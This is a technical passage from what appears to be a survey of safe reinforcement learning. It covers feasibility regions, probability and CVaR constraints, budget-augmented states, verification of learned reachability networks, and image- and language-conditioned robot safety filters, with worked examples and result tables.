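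Minimising C outside the region can bring a system back inside, while minimising the worst violation may not. Suppose a robot can either stay where it breaks a limit by 0.1 at every step, or escape by taking five steps that each break the limit by 1. Minimising the worst violation makes it stay for ever. If it minimises C instead, its choice depends on γ. At γ = 0.9, C is 1 for staying and about 4.1 for escaping, so the robot stays. At γ = 0.99, C is 10 for staying and about 4.9 for escaping, so it leaves. Ganai and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, the optimal policy re-enters the feasible region whenever some policy can, provided γ is close enough to 1.

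When outcomes are random, the definition of φ* has a weakness, because the policy with the lowest C may not have the lowest chance of a violation. For example, one route might have a violation of size 10 in 10% of runs, while another always has one of size 0.5. Ignoring discounting, C is 1 for the first route and 0.5 for the second. Under RESPO's definition, the second route is therefore the safest and φ* is 1, even though the first would avoid violations in 90% of runs.

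Wherever φ* is above zero, C is positive under every policy, so the requirement C(x) = 0 cannot be met. RESPO enforces this requirement with a single multiplier, which rises as long as the estimated cost is positive. Only the multiplier's upper limit and a shrinking learning rate stop the rise.

The network's training target is max{c(x), γφ(x′)}, so it learns another discounted safety critic rather than φ* itself. For the hovering drone at γ = 0.99, this critic would weight the reward by 0.91 instead of 0.

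Ganai and colleagues prove that, in finite settings with runs of limited length, the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum of their problem. Like the proof for Yu and colleagues' method, theirs requires smooth networks and separate learning speeds, with the feasibility estimate's speed between those of the policy and the multiplier. The contraction argument for the feasibility estimate applies to the discounted version. The learned policy's region approaches that of the safest policy only as the multiplier's upper limit grows. Their formula for a sufficient limit can give very large values, such as about 2.3 billion for rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99, runs of 1,000 steps, cost differences of at least 1 and a rarest event with probability 0.001.

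The main experiments covered six simulated tasks, each run for nine million steps with five random seeds. RESPO usually earned the highest reward of the constrained methods, with few or no violations. On a button-pressing task, Yu and colleagues' reachability method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. On the half-cheetah task, RESPO earned the highest reward of the constrained methods and had no violations. Making the feasibility estimate learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower reduced the reward, which supports the ordering of learning speeds. Replacing C with the worst violation led to very high costs.

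In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel without hitting the walls, staying more than 0.5 m apart and, if possible, within 0.8 m of each other. RESPO avoided the walls throughout by briefly breaking the distance rules, while the other plotted methods hit the wall. These experiments measured reward and cost, not the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. Ganai and colleagues added noise to the motion in the drone-circling task, but in several other tasks the randomness came mainly from the policy.

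### A probability limit for an endless run

In August 2026, Cordiano and colleagues found a way to enforce a limit on the undiscounted probability over an infinite horizon. They add three variables to the state:

- a flag that is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on
- a signal that is 1 only at the step of the first violation
- the current discount weight γᵗ, which applies to the task cost but not to the constraint.

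Each run has at most one first violation, so if the signal is 1 at that step and 0 at all others, its expected sum equals the probability of ever violating the constraint. Limiting this probability to ε then means requiring E[sum of signals] ≤ ε, which a multiplier method can handle. Unlike the bound from Boole's inequality, this sum counts a run with several violations only once.

A limit can still be met despite unlimited noise, but only if the chance of a first violation at step t falls fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay below ε. If the drone's risk of 0.001 halved at every step, its total risk would stay below 0.002. Cordiano and colleagues give the example of a system whose average squared distance from a target after t steps is at most ρᵗ times its starting value, for a fixed ρ below 1. If violations occur only at distance 1 or more, the total risk is at most the squared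 starting distance divided by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, a system that starts within 0.1 of the target meets a limit of 10%.

For each starting state, the program searches for the multiplier λ that brings the risk down to ε. Cordiano and colleagues argue that the resulting policy is deterministic and satisfies the risk limit. Their proof requires the risks of successive policies to converge, which may not happen. For example, if ε is 10% and two policies with risks of 5% and 20% are equally good at the final λ, the updates can alternate between them forever.

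The formulation also gives the agent no reason for caution after the first violation, because the signal never returns to 1. In the paper's test, a unicycle that had hit the obstacle continued along the path that minimized the objective. The formulation suits failures that end a run, but not tasks in which a robot should still avoid a second collision.

The unicycle moved at constant speed with bounded random disturbances, and the limit on the risk of hitting the obstacle was 10%. From one starting point, the unicycle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 simulated runs with the learned controller, at an average cost of 528. With a predictive controller that planned for 25 sampled disturbances, it hit the obstacle in 17%, at a cost of 672. The learned controller took about 0.01 seconds per decision, while the predictive controller took 2.94 seconds on average. Across 185 starting points, the learned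 controller's measured risk was within the limit at 168, between 10% and 20% at 11, and as high as 71% among the other six. Cordiano and colleagues attribute such deviations to approximation errors or limited data. The method also requires a model of the dynamics and the noise.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

A limit on the probability of a violation doesn't restrict how bad the violation can be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen share of all outcomes. Suppose the total violation is 0 in 99% of runs and 10 in the other 1%. The ordinary average is 0.1, the average over the worst 10% of runs is 1, and the average over the worst 1% is 10.

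*Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, 2024) applies this measure to a feasibility function. The network estimates the distribution of the discounted sum of violation sizes, and the controller keeps its CVaR below a threshold δ. Setting δ = 0 would still require the sum to be zero with probability one, because the sum cannot be negative. Günster considers this impractical because the network's estimated mean is always positive and a zero threshold would restrict exploration. The program instead adjusts δ after each episode, using the observed costs and a cost budget set by the designer.

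The CVaR estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the example above gives a CVaR of about 1.8 for the worst 10%, where the true value is 1. For the worst 1%, it gives about 2.8, where the true value is 10. Assuming a normal distribution can therefore overestimate the risk at one level and greatly underestimate it at another. Günster also tested a network that learns the quantiles directly, without assuming a normal distribution.

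The method combines the learned constraint with known robot dynamics. On balancing, navigation and air-hockey tasks, it matched or exceeded the compared methods' final performance and was safer during training. In air hockey, the estimated region shrank to a small part of the table early in training and then grew to cover much of the robot's side.

### Why a positive budget does not define an invariant set

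A budget on expected cost, as in the constrained Markov decision process, raises a similar problem. Suppose that from state A the future cost is 2 or 0 with equal chance, depending on the next state. The expected cost at A is 1, so A meets a budget of 1, but one of its successors has an expected cost of 2 and exceeds the budget. The set of states that meet the budget is therefore not invariant, even if the policy does exactly what the designer planned.

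Discounting can cause the same problem without any randomness. At γ = 0.9, the car that starts 5.4 m away at 10 m/s has a cost value of 3.49 under full braking, which meets a budget of 3.5. One step later, the violation is closer and the value rises to 3.87, which exceeds the budget. A zero budget avoids both problems, because every possible successor must then also have a cost value of zero.

A controller that applies the original budget again at every state therefore solves a different problem. It may reject a successor whose violations the plan had already accounted for, or allow new violations after many have already occurred. To preserve the original plan at A, it would have to assign a budget of 2 to the successor with more violations and 0 to the other.

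### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining budget z part of the state. It starts at the full budget and changes at each step by

z′ = (z − cost)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remainder in terms of the next step's costs. Since costs are never negative, an overspent budget stays overspent. The total therefore stays within the budget exactly when z ≥ 0 at every step. Yu and colleagues also use this state constraint, with h = −z.

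The feasible region now consists of pairs of a state and a budget. For the car at 5.4 m, the pair is feasible if the budget z is at least 3.49. After one step, a budget of 3.49 becomes 3.87, which is the minimum for the next state, so the new pair is also in the region.

With random outcomes, this constraint is stricter than the original because it must hold with probability one. A budget of 1 was enough at A on average, but now A needs 2. Sootla and colleagues intend this strictness, but it can exclude useful states and reduce reward if the designer only wanted to control an average.

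Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor γ at each step does not make late violations more important. At γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 1 grows to about 2.7 after 100 steps. After 459 steps without cost, it exceeds 100, which is the discounted total of a unit cost at every step forever. From then on, the robot may violate the constraint at every step and stay within its budget.

To enforce the constraint, *Sauté RL* replaces the task cost with an infinite cost once z is negative. Learning algorithms cannot use infinite values, so in practice the replacement is a finite cost n per step. Sootla and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bellman equation holds for every finite n, and that the optimal values approach those of the exact problem as n grows. For a fixed n, risking a violation may still lower the expected total cost. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 units of task cost but has a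 1% chance of exhausting the budget at once. At γ = 0.99, a cost of n at every step from then on has a discounted sum of 100n, so the expected penalty is n, and the shortcut is attractive unless n exceeds about 10. If the chance is 0.01%, n has to exceed about 1,000.

Once the budget has run out, every action incurs a cost of n from then on, whether the further violation is small or large. A designer who cares about recovery therefore needs a separate objective for those states.

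The extra variable also gives the agent more to learn. On a grid, 100 budget levels multiply the number of states by 100, and a neural network needs experience with many combinations of state and budget. In return, one policy can serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained with one budget can generalise to others, and that drawing the starting budget at random during training lets it learn a range of budgets. The method works with existing algorithms because it changes the environment rather than the learner. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies state augmentation to problems where the aim is a high average reward per step.

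## Errors in learned regions and how they are checked

The guarantees so far hold for exact feasibility functions. A neural network learns only an approximation F̂ of the exact function F, and even if F̂ is close to F, its zero-sublevel set may not be a feasible region.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the requirement to two conditions. Every state with F̂ ≤ 0 must satisfy the constraint now, and the policy must move from every such state to another state with F̂ ≤ 0. An exact reachability function meets both conditions, but a trained one may meet neither. In one comparison, a network from earlier work on a robot dog classified a starting state as safe by giving it a negative value. The value then rose above zero along the trajectory, which ended in a violation.

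### Two kinds of error

A state is false feasible if F̂ ≤ 0 although the policy will violate the constraint from there. It is false infeasible if F̂ > 0 although the policy would stay safe. False feasible states are dangerous because a controller may steer into them, while false infeasible states mainly reduce reward.

An error in F moves the boundary farther where F is less steep. An error of 0.001 in the braking car's reachability function moves the boundary by 1 mm. The cube of that function, F³, has the same zero-sublevel set but is flat at the boundary, so the same error moves the boundary by 10 cm, because 0.1³ = 0.001. A low average training error is therefore weak evidence that the region is accurate.

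Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that errors also make a learned constraint decay function positive almost everywhere. This is another reason for accepting values up to 0.1.

### Where the errors come from

Because F̂ learns from its own estimates, an underestimate just before a violation also lowers the values of earlier states. Discounting towards the present margin biases the values downward too.

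A policy that searches for a low F̂ will also find actions whose values the network underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0.5, so each leads to a violation, and the network's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. A given action has a 16% chance of looking safe, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten does.

A third source is the lack of data near the boundary, which gets worse as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. They consider an estimate of the constraint decay function averaged over K independent runs from one state, and prove that its expected relative error is at most

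|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps before the first violation. Both must be finite, so the result concerns states from which the policy eventually fails. They also prove, under assumptions about how the system approaches a violation, that a safer policy has a larger σ in states far from one.

For instance, a robot 10 steps from a hazard might move one step closer with probability 0.9 and one step away otherwise. It reaches the hazard after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A safer policy that moves closer with probability 0.6 takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. At γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound rises from about 0.3% to 24%, and the actual standard error rises from about 0.3% to 2.7%. The bound is loose because its second term does not shrink with more runs, while the actual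 error does.

The remedy is a second policy that tries to violate the constraint. Once more than 95% of recent states look feasible, this policy collects half of the data. Its data over-represent dangerous states, so the program reweights each sample by how likely the original policy was to take the same actions. Each weight is a product over many steps and can become very small. If each of 100 actions is 10% less likely under the original policy than under the second, the weight is about 0.00003. Training therefore keeps the two policies similar. On Safety-Gymnasium, the method had the fewest violations of those compared, and its returns were competitive or the best. The method requires a setting where deliberate violations do no harm.

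### Errors measured against a grid

For systems with few dimensions, researchers can compare F̂ with a numerical solution on a grid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s, can only turn left, turn right or go straight, and has to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 0.5 m. One network received the car's exact position and heading, while a second received camera images and the heading and had to learn the motion and the obstacle from data.

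| Share of all states | Exact state | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| False feasible | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False infeasible | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Correctly unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |

The two networks have almost the same F₁ score (0.987 and 0.984), a common measure of classification accuracy. But the network that uses exact states accepts 5% of the unsafe states, while the image network accepts 1.4% and rejects more safe states.

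The learned policy may fail to stay in a region even when the region is mostly correct. Of 250 states from which the exact controller avoids the obstacle, the policy given exact states avoided it from 246, and the policy given images avoided it from 240.

Grid solutions also have errors. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) point out in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* that grid methods for a related problem give no formal guarantee because nobody has quantified their discretisation error.

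### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is the stricter threshold mentioned earlier, F̂ ≤ −δ, with the margin δ chosen to cover the largest error in F̂. With an exact reachability function and δ = 0.5, the braking car would need 6 m instead of 5.5 m at 10 m/s, and the region would no longer include states where the car is parked less than 0.5 m from the obstacle.

A margin does not guarantee that the remaining set is invariant. Suppose F̂ = −δ at the current state and the true value is 0. The best next state may also have a true value of 0, and an error there can make F̂ as high as δ. The system would still be safe, but the controller's check would fail.

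Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, use a learned reachability function for a robot arm with 14 state variables. Each plan must end in a state that the function accepts. They prove that a valid plan will always exist if the function is exact and the first state is safe. The learned function is not exact, so they add a small margin, but the proof does not cover the learned function even with this margin. In simulation and on a real arm, their controller satisfied the constraints better than ordinary predictive control or a separate safety filter.

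A stricter threshold can also stop a robot from completing its task. In a simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. They used 50 starting positions to compare their reachability filter with the discounted failure critic that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2020.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
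|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the critic's threshold prevented three more accidents in 50 runs, but the robot failed to finish in 33 more runs. With the reachability filter, the robot had fewer accidents and finished more often, although the filter also used a margin (0.4).

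### Bounds from random tests

Random tests can bound how often a region is wrong. If we draw 1,000 states from the accepted region and none leads to a violation, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the region is false feasible. Lowering that figure to one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. Each run must also be long enough to reveal late violations.

Conformal prediction uses failures to choose the threshold. Suppose we collect 99 states from which the policy failed and set the threshold just below the lowest F̂ among them. If another failing state comes from the same distribution, its F̂ is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so the filter has at most a 1% chance of accepting it. This bound holds however inaccurate F̂ is, but a poor F̂ lowers the threshold and excludes more safe states.

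Both bounds are averages over the distribution of test states. A policy that favours states whose safety is overestimated may visit those few states far more often than random sampling would. Once a filter changes the robot's behaviour, the states the robot visits no longer follow the old distribution.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) cites several methods that use conformal prediction to obtain probabilistic guarantees for learned filters. It also describes Any-Body Guard, which samples a robot arm's joint positions to find a nearby region that is safe with a stated probability. Any-Body Guard trains no network and repeats the calculation for each robot while the robot runs.

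### Proving the conditions box by box

Formal verification covers every state, including those that no test sampled. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how a leading verifier works in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier takes a box of states, defined by a range for each state variable, and computes bounds that hold for every state in the box. To prove invariance, it must show for each box either that F̂(x) > 0 throughout, so the condition does not apply, or that F̂(x′) ≤ 0 throughout.

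For example, suppose a verifier checks the exact reachability function for full braking on a box with distances from 5 to 7 m and speeds from 9 to 10 m/s. After one step, the distance is at least 4 m and the speed is at most 9 m/s. Stopping from 9 m/s takes 4.5 m, so the upper bound on F(x′) is 0.5 and the check is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the box at 6 m. In the farther half, the next distance is at least 5 m, so F(x′) is at most −0.5 and the check passes. The nearer half contains the boundary and needs more splitting.

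A network's nonlinear units are the difficult parts to bound. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input z lies between −1 and 3, the verifier bounds the output from above by the line ¾(z + 1). At z = 0 this line gives 0.75, while the true output is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes the gap, because the unit is exactly linear on each side. The verifier combines such lines through all the layers to get one linear bound for the box, which takes about as much computation as a gradient calculation. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

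The full procedure has three stages:

1. Search for a counterexample by following the slope from many starting states. A single counterexample disproves the condition.
2. If the search finds none, compute bounds once for the whole box.
3. If these are inconclusive, keep splitting and searching until every box passes, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

If a verifier runs out of time, it has neither proved nor disproved the condition. This can happen even when the condition is true, as the car example shows. Under full braking, F stays constant, so every box that crosses the boundary contains one state with F(x) ≤ 0 and another with F(x′) > 0, however finely the boxes are split. A verifiable function needs some slack. For example, adding 10% to the stopping distance makes the value fall by 0.1 on the first step from 10 m/s, but shrinks the region by 0.55 m at that speed. A verifier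 still needs a small tolerance for a car parked on the line, because a parked car's value never changes.

### Regions that passed verification

Yang and colleagues put a verifier inside the training loop. They first train a reachability network in the usual way, then use a fast search to find batches of counterexamples and train the network further to correct them. When the search finds no more, an exact solver checks both conditions. If the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes.

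Correcting counterexamples tends to shrink the region, sometimes until it is empty. To counter this, training also lowers F̂ at states that satisfy the constraint and enter the current region in one step. If the region is valid, adding such states keeps it valid.

The solver treats each ReLU unit as either on or off. A network with N units can have up to 2^N on/off combinations, so Yang and colleagues also train the network to use the same combination for nearby states. Without such measures, checking a small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours. The table gives their results on an eight-core desktop processor. "Correction" includes failed verification attempts, and the last column gives the estimated share of the policy's truly feasible states that the verified region kept.

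| Task | State variables | Correction | Final verification | Feasible states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar drone | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
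| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

Verification time depends on more than the number of dimensions. The six-dimensional arm, which has linear dynamics, took 5.5 seconds, while the four-dimensional cart-pole took nearly three minutes. But the arm needed 15 verification attempts, and its final region left out 60% of the feasible states.

These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units. Yang and colleagues chose the exact solver because it can outperform more advanced verifiers on small networks. Li and colleagues argue that such solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

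### What a proof assumes

A proof holds only for the dynamics model given to the verifier. Yang and colleagues' solver requires every function to be piecewise linear, so for nonlinear systems they trained a second network to imitate the dynamics and verified the region for that network. They acknowledge the mismatch between the model and real robots. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier accepts more kinds of functions, including sines and products, but the user still has to supply the equations for the dynamics.

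A small modelling error can invalidate the verification result. If the real brakes provide 9.5 m/s² instead of 10, the car needs about 5.78 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a boundary correctly verified at 5.5 m for the assumed brakes is 28 cm too close. Serry and colleagues address this by proving their conditions for every disturbance in a known set. The system must also reach a target set from every state in their region, so the region can be smaller than the maximum feasible region. The proof depends on the real disturbances staying in the assumed set and on the next state staying inside the box that the verifier checked.

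Another option is to prove safety for a limited number of steps. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) computes, for each step, a set containing every state the policy can reach from a given set of initial states. If none of these sets contains a violation, the policy is safe for that many steps. The sets also include some unreachable states, and this excess can grow with each step. The method therefore trains several policies for different groups of initial states, which lengthens the verified period. It does not need an invariant set, but it guarantees nothing after the last verified step.

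### Regions over images

For some tasks, nobody can write down h. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets must not spill them, but its cameras cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag. Nakamura and colleagues learn the region from images in three steps:

1. A world model learns to compress each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict the next latent state after an action.
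2. A classifier learns h from labels. Training pushes h below −δ for observations labelled safe and above δ for those labelled as failures.
3. A reachability network learns F̂ from trajectories that the world model imagines, using the equation that discounts towards the present margin.

The classifier detects a spill once it has happened, while F̂ should detect when one has become unavoidable. In a plotted run of the block-lifting task, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. F̂ had turned positive at step 14, as they began to tip.

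For the bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories on a real arm and labelled the failures by hand. Of these, 1,000 used random actions, 150 showed safe lifts and 150 showed spills. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled a single sweet in one run with the filter and in one run without it, so the filter did not hinder it.

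The filter's errors depend on what is missing from the world model's training data. When the data for the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn would avoid the obstacle. This made the filter too cautious. Leaving failures out of the data is more dangerous, because the filter cannot avoid an outcome that the world model never predicts.

States that look alike but behave differently cause a further problem. The filter worked on bags of the same sweets in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of another brand, whose bags were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the bags as similar, while the prediction model had no information about the difference in how they moved.

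When the world model's predictions are random, the method averages over them, which can also hide the risk. Suppose the same latent state leads to a value of −1 (safe) in 90% of cases and +1 (failure) in the other 10%. The average is −0.8, so the filter accepts a state that leads to failure one time in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several predictions instead, which would be more cautious.

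### Constraints in words and filters for several robots

Each of these filters learns one constraint for one robot. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that also receives the constraint as text, such as an instruction to avoid a milk box. In two simulated tasks, wiping a table and moving a block, they compared it with separate filters for each object. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the arm hit an object it was told to avoid.

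| Task and input | No filter | Separate filters | Language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, exact state | 76 | 48 | 46 |
| Moving, cameras | 76 | 56 | 46 |
| Wiping, exact state | 84 | 18 | 48 |
| Wiping, cameras | 84 | 58 | 72 |

The language filter still allowed collisions in 46% of block-moving runs and 48% of table-wiping runs when it was given every object's exact position, so poor vision cannot be the only cause. With cameras, the filter also reduced success in moving the block from 100% to 40% and the share of the table wiped from 62% to 6%.

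The filter responded to the text. When the controller steered the arm towards one object at a time, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of the moving runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from training, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%.

In these experiments, h came from distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether eleven vision-language models could supply h from images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. Using its answers as h would put 44% of the failures inside the constrained set before F̂ was learned.

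*CrossSafe*, by the same three researchers, shares one filter among five two-armed robots. The filter receives the scene and a description of each link of the robot's arms, because the same hand movement can be safe for one robot but make another's elbow hit something. The researchers trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each robot held out in turn. Across five simulated tasks with an obstacle in the way, the unfiltered controller collided in 64.1% of runs. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on the robots it was trained on and 49.8% on the held-out robots.

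The result varied between robots. A filter trained on six-joint arms lowered collisions from 66.0% to 60.4% on the only robot with seven joints per arm. On another new robot, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The filter used γ = 0.9 and no safety margin, so discounting may have contributed to the remaining collisions, but Tabbara and colleagues did not test this.

In all these systems, F̂ ≤ 0 describes a latent state, not a physical one. It means that, according to the world model or the simulated training data, the robot can keep avoiding failure as defined by h. A verifier could in principle prove that a set of latent states is invariant under a learned prediction model, but the latent state for the bag has 98,304 numbers, and the largest system in Yang and colleagues' verification tests had six. Even a successful proof would not show that the labels were right, that the predictions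 match the real bag, or that a safe and an unsafe bag cannot produce the same latent state.
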